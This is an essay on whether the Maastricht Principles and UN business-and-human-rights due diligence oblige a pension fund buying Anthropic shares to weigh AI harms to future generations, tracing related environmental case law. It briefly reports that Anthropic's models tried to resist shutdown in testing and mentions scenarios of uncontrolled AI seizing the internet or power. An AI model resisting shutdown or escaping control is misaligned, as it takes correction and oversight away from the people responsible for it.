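# The human rights of future generations, the Maastricht Principles and AI risk

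## The question and the ideas it depends on

The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations are 36 principles that a group of legal experts adopted on 3 February 2023. The experts hold that future people, who do not exist yet, have human rights, and that businesses must carry out due diligence for them. The experts name artificial intelligence as one possible source of violations. If they are right, an investor considering shares in an AI company has to think about harms to people whose parents are not born yet.

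In November 2026, a pension fund can buy shares in Anthropic at the offer price before the company lists on the Nasdaq exchange. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude and is a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Alongside the usual business hazards, its share filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The full sentence, which DMNews printed in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), is more guarded than the headlines, because Anthropic attributes the concern to people inside and outside the company and ties the danger to advanced systems that lack appropriate safeguards, oversight and security.

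In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his warning in September 2026 that AI might be able, within a year or as little as six months, to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet. *How do you price the end of the world?* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in the same month an Anthropic researcher resigned and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%.

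Pension funds have made this choice differently. The Danish fund PKA invested early in Anthropic and kept adding money. Days before the listing, it expected its stake to be worth 1.5 to 2 billion kroner more than it had paid, according to B.T.'s *Anthropics børsnotering giver pensionskasse milliardgevinst* (2026). Krog (2026) reported in *Danmarks største pensionsselskab siger nej* that PFA, Denmark's largest pension company, stayed out of the offering because the risk was too great. In the United States, some of the biggest public pension plans stood to gain from the listing, according to Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*.

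A human rights review examines how a company's activities may affect other people, whereas an investment committee normally uses "risk" to mean risk to the fund's own money. If a fund carries out such a review of an AI developer, it will consider the developer's staff, its users and the people who live next to its data centres. It will also count a child born in 2025, who will be 55 in 2080. The question is whether it should count someone born in 2080.

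A pension fund member who is 22 in 2026 will be 76 in 2080, and probably drawing a pension. The fund already has to plan for that year in its accounts, so it can't easily dismiss 2080 as too distant to think about. It is unclear whether the fund also owes anything, as a matter of human rights, to people who will be babies then.

### Existential risk and how AI could bring it about

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second part is as important as the first, because many people would survive some of the outcomes people fear from AI.

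There are three main routes:

- **Extinction.** AI systems that nobody can control kill everyone, or people use AI to build a weapon that does.
- **Collapse with survivors.** A catastrophe kills a large part of humanity and wrecks the institutions and infrastructure that the rest depend on. This counts as existential only if recovery never comes.
- **Permanent loss of control or freedom.** Humanity survives, perhaps in some comfort, but AI systems or a small group commanding them hold power that nobody can take back.

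Anthropic's filing briefly mentions the causes of all three. Ortutay quotes the company's warning that more autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". The company also disclosed, according to DMNews, that its models had tried to resist shutdown during testing, and that its most capable ones could give meaningful help to someone building chemical or biological weapons.

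If AI led to a collapse or a permanent tyranny, people born in 2080 would have bad lives, whereas if it led to extinction before then, nobody would be born in 2080. It is therefore much easier to say whose rights have been violated in the first two cases than in the third.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The main international standard for the fund's review is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie, a Harvard professor and the UN Secretary-General's special representative, developed the 31 principles over six years, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. The principles create no new obligations in international law. The UN human rights office explained the part on business responsibilities in an interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012).

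The framework has three parts. States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by others, including companies. Businesses have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing those rights and deal with any harm they are involved in. Victims need access to a remedy.

The duty of states is a standard of conduct. A government breaches it by failing to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuses by companies on its territory, not merely because an abuse occurs. The responsibility of businesses applies whether or not the government meets its duty, and it goes beyond compliance with national law. A fund therefore cannot end its review of a developer just because the developer has broken no AI statute.

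Under the United Nations guide, a benefit in one area does not cancel a failure to respect human rights in another. AI developers often defend their work by pointing to what it will do for medicine or science. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they had set up the company in large part to help the world realise AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. These benefits may be real, and may be good reasons for a government to permit the technology, but in this framework they don't offset a human rights harm.

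The practical core of the responsibility is human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which a business identifies, prevents, tracks and reports its actual and potential harms to human rights. It has four steps, and for the pension fund they would look roughly like this:

1. **Assess.** The fund works out how the developer's activities could harm people, ideally before it buys and then again at intervals. The United Nations text describes the aim as understanding "the specific impacts on specific people". The fund should consult those people where it can, and turn to independent experts or civil society where it can't.
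2. **Integrate and act.** Someone at the fund takes responsibility for the findings, with a budget and the authority to act on them. What the fund should do then depends on how it is involved in the harm and how much influence it has.
3. **Track.** The fund checks whether its response is working, using indicators and feedback from inside and outside, including from affected people.
4. **Communicate.** It tells outsiders what it has done. A business whose operations pose risks of severe harm should report formally.

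Human rights due diligence weighs risks differently from ordinary investment due diligence. An investor usually multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. In human rights due diligence, the predominant factor is the severity of a harm, which depends on its gravity, how many people it affects and how far it can be undone. A low probability does not offset that severity.

The first step will also be hard to apply to future people. Nobody can interview a person who will be born in 2080, and "specific people" is an odd description of people whose identities depend on which couples meet over the coming decades. Falling back on experts might make up for the missing interviews, but it does less to settle whether future people belong in the assessment at all.

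### Investors are businesses too

The Guiding Principles apply to institutional investors as well as to companies that run factories and mines. The UN human rights office made this clear in 2013, as the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) has pointed out. In *Investors, environmental, social and governance approaches and human rights* (2024), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights confirmed that the principles apply to every investor, whatever its size, location, ownership or type of asset. The report covers public and private pension funds, and the Working Group expects states to make sure that the pension funds they own comply.

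A shareholding is enough to create the connection. The UN human rights office has confirmed that a financial institution has a "business relationship" with a company when it buys and holds the company's shares, even when a bank does so for a client, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN human rights office confirms banks have human rights responsibilities*.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights expects a more thorough initial review from an investor buying into a private company than from one holding a large fund that tracks an index. PKA, which bought Anthropic shares years before the listing, would therefore face a higher expectation than a fund that comes to own a few of those shares because an index provider added them.

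Practice is far behind. The Working Group cited 2022 data showing that fewer than 3% of 400 financial institutions disclosed a process for identifying human rights risks in their financing activities beyond what the law required. Guidance on technology is also unfinished. In April 2026 the UN human rights office's B-Tech project, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies, was consulting investors in Tokyo on data and AI. According to Swissnex's *Beyond Algorithms and Capital*, the discussion centred on business models built on personal data and their effects on privacy, equality and free expression. These harms are serious, but they mostly affect people now alive.

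### Cause, contribute, directly linked

How much the fund must do depends on its part in the harm. Ruggie (2016) stressed that the Guiding Principles recognise three forms of involvement, each with its own responsibility.

A business *causes* a harm when its own activities bring it about, as when a factory exposes its workers to danger without safety equipment. Investors in AI will rarely cause harm in this sense, because the developer trains and runs the models. But a technology group that finances and operates its own laboratory could. If a system it was testing escaped its control and people died, the group would have caused those deaths. A business in this position should stop or prevent the harm and help to remedy any that occurs.

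A business *contributes* when its conduct helps or pushes someone else to do harm. In one example from the United Nations guide, a company changes an order at the last minute but keeps the deadline and the price, and its supplier breaks labour standards to deliver. A comparable case in AI would be a venture fund that has a seat on a developer's board and makes its next payment conditional on a launch date too early for the safety tests. The fund should withdraw the condition, use its influence to reduce any remaining danger, and help remedy any harm that follows.

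A harm is *directly linked* to a business when a company the business has a relationship with causes the harm, and the harm is connected to the business's own operations, products or services, but the business has not contributed to it. The guide gives the example of a lender whose loan pays for a project that evicts communities in breach of agreed standards. A pension fund with a small stake in an AI developer most naturally fits this category. The fund does not owe the victims a remedy, but it has to use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the developer does. If it has too little leverage, it should seek more, for instance by joining with other shareholders. If that fails, it should consider selling its stake, after weighing whether the sale would itself harm human rights.

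Leverage over Anthropic is likely to be limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special share.

The boundaries between these categories are not fixed. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights warned that an investor which fails to use its leverage could, in some cases of ongoing harm, move from being linked to the harm to contributing to it. It is not obvious how this warning applies to a catastrophe that happens once, since "ongoing" better describes harms such as river pollution. There is also some doubt about which category fits a fund that buys shares in the offering itself, because its money goes to the developer and may help to train the next model, whereas someone who buys the same shares a week later pays only another investor.

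### Six steps from future people to an investor's decision

For the person born in 2080 to change what the fund does, six claims have to hold.

1. **Future people hold rights.** People who do not exist yet must be able to have human rights that bind those alive now. The fund might still care about them on grounds of intergenerational equity, the principle that benefits and burdens should be fairly shared between present and future generations. But that principle need not give anyone a right, and a human rights review is about rights.
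2. **The AI harm would violate those rights.** This seems plausible for someone born into a permanent tyranny. Extinction is harder, because it leaves nobody in 2080 to suffer the violation.
3. **The harm is foreseeable enough.** A business can't answer for every disaster that someone can imagine. The developer's own warnings help here, but a warning in a share filing is also something that lawyers write to protect the company.
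4. **Business due diligence reaches it.** Even if states owe duties to future people, it does not follow that companies and investors must look for harms to them under the Guiding Principles.
5. **Counting future people changes how harms are ranked.** An AI disaster that kills everyone alive would be at or near the top of any list already. Future people may make more difference to harms that the living would find tolerable and their descendants could not reverse.
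6. **An investor must act differently as a result.** A fund with a tiny stake and hardly any voting power might accept all of the above and find that it should do just what it would have done anyway: ask questions, vote, join other shareholders, and perhaps sell.

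## How law came to recognise duties to future generations

Nearly all of the law on future generations concerns the environment. Judges and diplomats developed it in disputes about rainforests, nuclear waste and the climate, and none of the leading cases involves AI. It still matters to the pension fund because it shows how far courts and governments were willing to recognise duties to future generations before the Maastricht Principles, and how far they have recognised them since.

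### Rights, duties and goals

A legal text about future generations may give them a right, place a duty on the living, or set a goal. If people born in 2080 have a right to a liveable climate, anyone who ruins the climate wrongs them, and a guardian could in principle sue in their name, as a parent can sue for a baby. A duty gives them less, because a government may have to protect the climate for their sake, and a court may even order it to, without their having any claim of their own. If the text only sets a goal, a government can miss it without breaking the law.

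The first of the six steps, that future people hold rights, depends on this difference. But lawyers often mention rights, duties and future generations in the same sentence, so it takes some care to see who holds the rights and who owes the duties.

An early example is the Stockholm Declaration, which governments adopted in June 1972 at the UN's first major conference on the environment. In its first principle they recognised a fundamental right to freedom, equality and adequate living conditions in a decent environment, and a solemn responsibility to protect that environment for present and future generations. Living people have both the right and the responsibility, and future generations benefit if the living meet that responsibility. The declaration did not bind the governments that adopted it, so even the responsibility was closer to a goal than a legal duty.

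### A complaint on behalf of the unborn

In April 1980 a resident of Port Hope, an Ontario town of 10,000 people, tried to get more than that for the people who would live there after her. Between 1945 and 1952 a state-owned company, Eldorado Nuclear, had dumped radioactive waste in the town. Residents later built their houses with material from the dumps, not knowing what it was. After a partial clean-up, about 200,000 tons remained at eight "temporary" sites, one of them roughly 100 yards from the public swimming pool.

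She complained to the UN Human Rights Committee under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on behalf of herself, 129 neighbours who had authorised her, and the present and future generations of Port Hope. She argued that the waste threatened the right to life of all of them because radiation causes cancer and genetic defects. Robb reprinted the decision, *E.H.P. v. Canada*, in *International Environmental Law Reports*.

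Canada replied that the treaty gave nobody the right to complain on behalf of future generations. In October 1982 the Committee left that question open, because the woman could complain for herself and her 129 neighbours. It treated her mention of future generations as an expression of concern, meant to show how important the matter was. It then rejected the whole complaint because she had not first gone to the Canadian courts.

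Later judges have often been able to avoid the question in the same way, because pollution that will hurt people in 2080 usually also hurts someone alive today, who can bring the case. Judges would have to answer the question only if a harm fell on future people alone.

### The planetary trust

Two years after the Port Hope decision, the American law professor Edith Brown Weiss (1984) argued in *The Planetary Trust* that the human species holds the planet's natural and cultural resources in trust for all its generations. In an ordinary trust, a trustee looks after property for a beneficiary. In Brown Weiss's account, each generation is both a trustee for those that follow and a beneficiary entitled to use what it has inherited. She developed the idea in her 1989 book, *In Fairness to Future Generations*.

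The trust has three principles. A generation must conserve *options*, meaning the diversity of natural and cultural resources, so that its successors can solve their own problems and pursue their own values. It must conserve *quality* by passing the planet on in no worse condition than when it received it. And it must conserve *access* by giving its own members fair use of this inheritance and keeping that use open to later generations.

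A generation can preserve quality without preserving options, and vice versa. The United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*, a later account of the theory, illustrates this with a trust that owns shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If the trustee swaps these for shares in worse energy and computer companies, the quality of the portfolio falls but its diversity stays the same. If the trustee puts everything into a single oil company, the portfolio may keep its value but lose its diversity. Similarly, a generation could keep the air and water clean but lose much of the planet's genetic diversity.

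The theory allows people to use up some of a resource if they also leave their successors enough income and knowledge to find a substitute. It doesn't require them to keep the world as it is or to guess what people in 2080 will want.

The argument for these duties starts from equality between generations. No generation knows in advance when it will live, how many members it will have or how many generations there will be. Such a generation would want to inherit the planet in at least as good a condition as any earlier generation had, so each should pass it on in that condition. If one fails, the next must repair the damage, though it can spread the cost over time, for instance by issuing bonds.

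Brown Weiss wanted future generations to have rights, in addition to the duties the living owe them. A duty can exist without a corresponding right: people may have a moral obligation to give to charity, for example, without any particular person having a right to the money. She favoured including rights mainly because they have more moral force and direct attention to what each generation will actually have. She also thought that without them, the living would be tempted to define their obligations in their own favour.

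Rights don't remove this temptation, because living people would also write them, interpret them and decide whether to enforce them. Brown Weiss recognised part of this difficulty. In her account, the rights begin as a moral protection that lawmakers must turn into law, and a guardian would have to enforce them on behalf of future generations.

She also assigned the rights to generations as groups rather than to individuals. This was her answer to the non-identity problem, the puzzle that an act which changes who is born seems not to harm the people born because of it. Other lawyers criticised this choice most persistently, partly because of a case in the Philippines.

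### The Philippine children and the argument with Barresi

In *Oposa vs. Factoran*, a group of children, acting through their parents, asked the Philippine courts to stop the government from leasing large areas of original rainforest to loggers. A lower court dismissed the case, but in July 1993 the Supreme Court revived it and held that the children could sue on behalf of themselves, others of their generation and succeeding generations.

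The court relied on the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology and on what it called intergenerational responsibility. The judges reasoned that by asserting their own right to a sound environment, the children were also carrying out their obligation to protect that right for later generations. The children could therefore go to court on behalf of people not yet born. The judges did not say whether those people already had a right or would acquire one at birth. They also did not rule on the logging leases, because the case had yet to go to trial.

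Four years later, Paul Barresi's *Beyond Fairness to Future Generations* (1997) attacked Brown Weiss's theory in the *Tulane Environmental Law Journal*. Barresi shared her aim but asked why countries would ever give up their existing legal order for hers, which included international commissions to hear complaints about violations of planetary rights.

Barresi thought the plan needed the support of the Western democracies, which had caused much of the damage to the ozone layer and the climate and had the money to repair it. Their legal tradition treats human rights as belonging to individuals. Most human rights treaties do too, with occasional exceptions such as the right of peoples to self-determination. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights recognises far more group rights, but Barresi thought this only emphasised how foreign such rights were to the West.

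He also doubted that generations could make a contract with each other. Western law normally requires both sides to give something, and a future generation that merely accepts what the living promise gives nothing. Nor can it promise anything in return, because its members don't exist yet.

Barresi proposed a contract among living people in the same country. Each would promise the others to use the Earth sustainably, because nobody can be sure of leaving enough for their own descendants unless everyone else uses it sustainably too. Future people would benefit from the contract without being parties to it. Countries could then make similar promises to each other. He thought this would work because natural selection has made people care about their descendants, though they care most about close relatives and least about the descendants of distant strangers.

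In *A Reply to Barresi's “Beyond Fairness to Future Generations”*, Brown Weiss conceded that it would be possible to speak only of obligations, as the legal philosophers John Austin and Hans Kelsen had, and that group rights might cause difficulty in the United States and Britain. But she argued that the theory also had to make sense in African and Asian traditions, because developing countries would cause a growing share of the damage. She added that a generation holds its rights as a class until it is alive, when its members acquire individual rights.

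She also argued that the law was already moving towards her view. She cited the Philippine case and noted that an executive order later cancelled 65 of the leases. Her other example was Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states. He wrote in 1996 that the rights of future generations were no longer "merely an embryonic right struggling for recognition" and had become part of international law.

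Barresi (1998), in *Advocacy, Frame, and the Intergenerational Imperative*, replied to Brown Weiss that people can care about future generations without giving them rights. In two of the four ICJ cases she had used, the majority expressed concern for future generations but granted them no rights, and in the other two it did not discuss their welfare. Only Weeramantry, writing alone, spoke of rights, and he repeatedly cited Brown Weiss. Barresi added that governments could sign the treaty preambles she had relied on without having to do anything. He accepted that her case would be much stronger if an international body adopted a declaration of future people's rights in an enforceable form.

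Barresi was right about the state of the law. His alternative is less convincing, because it makes the protection of future people depend on how closely they seem related to those now in power. A Danish fund could do a great deal for Danes born in 2080 and hardly anything for Bangladeshis born in the same year, whereas human rights are supposed to protect people equally, whatever their nationality.

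In February 1994 experts met under the auspices of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, together with the Cousteau Society, to draft a universal declaration of the human rights of future generations. The society had collected more than 1.5 million signatures for a similar bill of rights. In November 1997, however, UNESCO's member states instead adopted a non-binding *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations*. Its title does not mention rights, and its first article gives present generations a responsibility to safeguard the "needs and interests" of present and future generations.

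### Climate cases in Colombia, Germany and Strasbourg

Twenty years later, climate change brought the subject back to the courts. The Colombian Supreme Court went furthest towards recognising the rights of future generations. Twenty-five children and young people, aged 7 to 25, sued the government over the destruction of the Amazon. Colombia had promised to end net deforestation in its part of the forest by 2020, but deforestation across the country had risen by 44% in 2016, and about 70,000 hectares of that year's losses were in the Amazon.

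The claimants used a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights. A lower court had dismissed their claim because it considered deforestation a collective problem. The Supreme Court of Colombia's *STC4360-2018* (2018) reversed that decision. The judges wrote of the "environmental rights of future generations", which they based on solidarity within the human species and the intrinsic value of nature. They described descendants as owners of the planet's resources, even though they do not yet hold them. In the judges' view, this created a binding legal relationship that limits the present generation's freedom to act.

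The court recognised the Colombian Amazon itself as a subject of rights and gave the government four months to produce a plan against deforestation. It also gave ministries five months to draw up an "intergenerational pact" with the claimants, scientists and affected communities to reduce deforestation to zero.

The court's strong statements about the unborn seem to recognise a right in the full sense, but it could have made the same orders without them. A *tutela* succeeds only if the claimants prove a violation of their own rights, and these claimants could do so because they expected to be adults during the warming officially forecast for 2041 to 2070. At one point the judges counted the children who had brought the case among the "future generations". The Maastricht Principles would place these children in the present generation, because they define future generations as only people who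 do not exist yet.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt with the point more precisely in March 2021, in *Neubauer*. According to the law professor Gerd Winter, the claimants were minors and adults, most of whom lived in Germany and some in Bangladesh and Nepal. They challenged a climate law that required Germany to cut its emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. The court announced in *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) that the law violated fundamental rights because it did not specify further cuts from 2031 onwards. It rejected the rest of the complaints.

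The court's reasoning concerned the freedom of people already alive. Because almost everything people do involves some emissions, Germany would have to restrict the claimants' lives drastically after 2030 if it used up most of its remaining allowance by then. The legislature therefore had to spread the burden more fairly over time.

The judges treated the unborn separately, writing in the *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) that the state's duty to protect life and health can also give rise to an "objective duty to protect future generations". In German constitutional law, an objective duty binds the state without giving any individual a claim. The court explained that future generations do not yet hold fundamental rights. Germany therefore has a legal duty for the sake of people born in 2080, even though they have no corresponding right.

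The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar position in April 2024, in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*. An association of older Swiss women argued that their government was exposing them to dangerous heatwaves by doing too little about climate change. The court agreed that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. It also stated that states' obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights extend to people now alive.

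Future generations still affected the outcome. The judges observed that these generations will probably bear a growing burden and, in a passage that the Australian legal scholar Peter Lawrence highlights, that they have "no possibility of participating in relevant current decision-making processes". This helped persuade the Strasbourg court to relax its rules on who may bring a case, although the case itself concerned the rights of living people. The court allowed the association to sue but rejected the four women's individual complaints because it did not accept that they were victims in the legal sense.

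### The UN declaration of 2024

In September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, the UN's member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. They defined future generations as those that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet, which matches the definition in the Maastricht Principles. They promised to safeguard the "needs and interests" of these generations, a phrase UNESCO had used in 1997.

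The declaration contains much about human rights in general, but it does not recognise future generations as holding them. The Maastricht experts had published their principles the year before, so the diplomats had a full set of rights available, but they chose political commitments, which are goals in legal terms. In the year of the declaration, Brown Weiss wrote in *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* that the future of her planetary trust was "in danger" because countries were mostly focused on short-term problems and national action.

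### The two advisory opinions of July 2025

In July 2025, two international courts addressed duties to future generations in advisory opinions on climate change. Courts give advisory opinions to answer legal questions, not to decide disputes. These opinions don't bind states in the way a judgment does, but governments and other courts take them seriously.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against many Latin American and Caribbean states, was the bolder of the two. It had already mentioned future generations in a judgment about pollution from a smelter at La Oroya in Peru. Now it wrote that the grounds for human rights extend beyond the people alive today to humanity as a moral and legal community that endures over time. The court said states should avoid placing disproportionate burdens on present or future generations. In practice, it held, a state that promises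 carbon neutrality by a distant year must also take immediate and intermediate measures to reach it.

The Inter-American Court found "an emerging trend towards recognising future generations as rights holders", and referred to the Maastricht Principles in support. This is the strongest backing the idea has had from an international court, although the court did not rule that future generations hold rights now. Lawrence points out that the court also left it unclear whether anyone could bring a claim to it on their behalf.

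The UN General Assembly raised the subject more directly with the ICJ. It asked what obligations states have to protect the climate "for present and future generations", and what legal consequences follow for states that harm people in those generations. Several participants sent detailed arguments. Vanuatu, the Pacific island state that had led the campaign for the opinion, argued that states must respect and ensure the rights of future generations.

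The court described the living as trustees of humanity, tasked with preserving dignified living conditions and passing them on, which is close to Brown Weiss's language of 1984. But it did not decide whether states owe future generations anything. It treated intergenerational equity as a guide to interpreting existing rules, and the principle can't displace those rules or go beyond their limits. States must give "due regard" to the interests of future generations and the long-term effects of their conduct when they plan and carry out climate policy.

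Suppose a government approves a new coal mine. Under the ICJ's test, its officials have to consider how the mine will affect people in 2080, but the test doesn't specify how much weight to give those people. Lawrence worries that states could meet the test just by saying they have considered future generations, then carry on as before.

Foster is more hopeful in *Due Regard for Future Generations*. She sees due regard as a test that lawyers can use in court and in policy debates, and expects it to come to include further requirements, such as analysing the interests in question. She also thinks the court could have gone further using existing law. States already have a duty not to let activities on their territory injure others, and those others could include people in the future. Nothing in the opinion prevents a later court from interpreting the duty this way.

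The court's vice-president, the Ugandan judge Julia Sebutinde, criticised her colleagues for leaving this part of the question unanswered. In a separate opinion, she concluded that states have obligations to future generations as well as present ones to protect the climate. According to Foster, she took into account the UN declaration of 2024 and the Maastricht Principles. Lawrence agrees with her criticism, but notes that she did not fully explain why the duty to prevent environmental harm should extend to people who do not exist yet.

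Her conclusion also concerned duties owed to future generations, which is a smaller step than giving them human rights. Both the Inter-American Court and Sebutinde drew on a text written by people who wanted the law to recognise these rights. Barresi found something similar in the 1990s, when the judge who wrote about rights was citing the scholar who had proposed them. Such citations can help to change the law over time, but they are weak evidence that it had already changed.

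The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights may be the next court to rule. It has received a request for an opinion on what African states must do about climate change, and the request lists future generations among the vulnerable groups. The opinion was still pending in September 2026. The African Charter already gives rights to peoples as well as individuals, so the judges would have less difficulty with group rights than Barresi expected Western lawyers to have.

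### Beyond the environment

The nearest thing to a precedent for AI is the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on whether a state could ever lawfully threaten or use nuclear weapons. The judges noted that such weapons could destroy all civilisation and the planet's entire ecosystem, and were a serious danger to future generations. They held that a court applying the law on the use of force and the law of war has to take account of the weapons' "ability to cause damage to generations to come".

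This time the statement came from the majority, and it concerned a technology that threatens human survival. But the majority gave future generations no rights, and their interests did not settle the case. The court could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, when its own survival was at stake.

In Article 3 of UNESCO's 1997 declaration, member states said that present generations should strive to ensure the continuation of humankind. Read literally, this covers extinction from any cause, including AI, although "should strive" expresses only a goal.

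Brown Weiss thought that the treaty against genocide and the ban on racial discrimination arguably protect future generations as much as present ones. But almost any decision by a government or a business affects who will live in the future and how, and she feared that concern for future generations could become "a blunt instrument to thwart proposals for change". She therefore wanted her theory to limit the living only in cases of long-term environmental damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse. An AI catastrophe could easily be as irreversible, but it would not usually be environmental.

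According to Lawrence, the German legal scholar Jochen Rauber has argued that the ICJ's requirement of due regard applies beyond the climate. If he is right, a government deciding how to regulate frontier AI developers may have to consider people born in 2080. The requirement would still fall on the government. In all the court cases from Port Hope to Strasbourg, the claimants complained about a state or its agencies, and no court had to decide what a company or its shareholders owed to the unborn.

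## What the Maastricht Principles say, and what legal force they have

The Maastricht Principles could go further than these courts because the experts who adopted them weren't deciding a case or negotiating for a government. Under the Principles, future generations have every human right that living people have. It is unclear how much of this was already law when the experts wrote it.

### Who wrote them

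Sandy Liebenberg, a South African law professor and former vice-chair of the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, chaired a drafting group of seven. The other members were Ashfaq Khalfan of Oxfam America, Carroll Muffett of the Center for International Environmental Law, the Cree lawyer Sharon Venne-Manyfingers, the climate lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, and Magdalena Sepúlveda Carmona and Miloon Kothari, who had both been independent human rights experts for the UN. *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) describes close to six years of research and discussion with academics, human rights officials, campaign groups, Indigenous Peoples and social movements. The experts adopted the text on 3 February 2023 and published it that July.

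The published text has 58 endorsers, including all seven drafters. The endorsers include Navi Pillay, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Tony Oposa, the lawyer who brought the Philippine children's case. The most interesting names for an investor are Surya Deva, who had served on the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, and Fernanda Hopenhaym, who was a member when she signed. But everyone signed in a personal capacity, so neither committed the Working Group to the text. No endorser gave an affiliation with a company, an investor or an AI laboratory.

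Experts had already produced three similar texts in Maastricht. The Limburg Principles of 1986 covered how states should carry out the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, one of the two main UN human rights treaties. The Maastricht Guidelines of 1997 covered what counts as a violation of those rights. Another set of Maastricht Principles, from 2011, covered states' obligations to people outside their borders.

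In 1986 and 1997 the experts were interpreting a treaty for people it clearly protected. In 2011 they extended states' duties to people beyond their borders, and in 2023 to future generations. The later texts also draw on the earlier ones. For example, the 2023 drafters cite the 2011 principles to explain why a state must control its companies abroad.

### Future people and their rights

Principle 1 defines future generations as those "that do not yet exist but will exist" and who will inherit the Earth. A person born in 2080 fits this definition, but a child born in 2025 does not. If humanity goes extinct, the people who would otherwise have been born don't fit it either, because they will never exist.

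The drafters later published an official explanation of about 250 pages, *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025). They accept that nobody can identify the individuals who will be alive in the future, but point out that we can still describe them as a group, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180. They think that if we can foresee that these residents will lose fundamental rights unless we change our conduct, it follows logically that we have human rights obligations to them. This inference needs more support, because we might have a duty to protect them without their having any rights now.

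Principle 2 contains the most important legal claim, that future generations "are legally entitled to human rights". The experts give three bases for it:

1. International law recognises human rights for all people and does not restrict them to those now alive.
2. International law recognises obligations towards future generations and seeks to ensure intergenerational equity.
3. The laws, customs and values of states, peoples and belief systems around the world contain general principles that recognise such obligations, or that protect everyone's rights without regard to time.

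The claim rests mainly on the first basis. As Brown Weiss recognised in the 1980s, obligations towards people can exist without those people having rights, so the second basis could be correct and still not support the claim. The third has the same weakness wherever the laws and customs contain only duties.

Under Principle 5, all human beings past, present and future are equal in dignity, and future generations have every individual and collective right, including the rights to development, peace and self-determination. Principle 6 adds a right to enjoy these rights equally, and treats discounting the effects of present conduct on future lives as a form of discrimination. Barresi and Brown Weiss had argued about whether the rights of future generations belong to individuals or groups. The experts recognized both, and in their text future generations include "persons, groups and peoples".

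Brown Weiss's idea of a trust reappears in Principle 8, under which each generation must act as trustee of the Earth for those that follow. The experts also extended the trust to the Moon.

### The duties of states and others

Human rights lawyers usually divide a state's obligations into three kinds, and Principle 13 applies this division to future generations. A state must *respect* their rights by not endangering them itself, *protect* them by stopping others from doing so, and *fulfil* them by taking positive steps. For example, a government might refrain from building a permanent mass surveillance system, regulate a company that sells one, and set up an office to check how every new law would affect people in 2080.

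The experts list violations under each heading, 39 in all. Ten of the 17 failures to respect concern natural resources, the climate or waste. Elsewhere in the list, a state violates future people's rights if it fails to phase out fossil fuels as fast as possible, lets irreplaceable topsoil degrade, or does not do enough to reduce inequality between countries. Some of the duties these violations imply have a basis in treaties that states have signed. Others require policies that many governments openly reject, so it is harder to read the whole list as a description of existing law.

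The remaining principles cover other actors and remedies. Under Principle 25, businesses must respect future people's rights and carry out human rights due diligence for them. International financial institutions must not finance policies that impair those rights. Under Principle 27, every person has some duty to respect and promote those rights. States must also let representatives of future generations go to court, and provide compensation or a public apology where appropriate.

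### The provisions on AI

The Maastricht Principles mention AI by name once. Under Principle 17(m), a state violates its obligation to respect future generations' rights by developing or using AI systems "that threaten the full enjoyment of human rights" by those generations. This item is listed between surveillance technology and weapons of mass destruction.

Because 17(m) concerns what states do, it could apply to an army that built an AI system to run its weapons. It does not apply directly to Anthropic when the company trains Claude, or to a pension fund that buys Anthropic's shares. The conduct of private companies falls under the state's obligation to protect.

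A state breaches that obligation under Principle 19(f) if it fails to regulate dangerous scientific work effectively, or to ban it where appropriate. Work counts as dangerous if it poses a "reasonably foreseeable and substantial" risk to future generations' rights. The experts give genetic engineering and geo-engineering as examples, and the Commentary on 19(f) mainly discusses those two. But the examples are not exhaustive, and training a new AI model is scientific research in any ordinary sense. If the danger is great enough, a government might therefore have to ban some training.

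Principle 24(c) adds that states must prevent corporations under their jurisdiction from conduct, at home or abroad, that would create a "reasonably foreseeable risk" of impairing future people's rights. The experts left out the word "substantial" here, and they said that states "should", rather than "must", provide courts or other bodies to hold the corporations accountable. Under this principle, the United States would have to prevent Anthropic from creating such a risk for people born in Bangladesh in 2080. Denmark might have to supervise PKA's investment in Anthropic, only if buying shares in a developer counts as conduct that creates the risk.

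Two other items could apply to AI, though neither mentions it. Principle 19(d) covers failure to protect future generations from biological threats, and Anthropic has warned that its models could help someone build a biological weapon. Principle 19(i) covers failure to protect the right to work when new technology puts it at risk.

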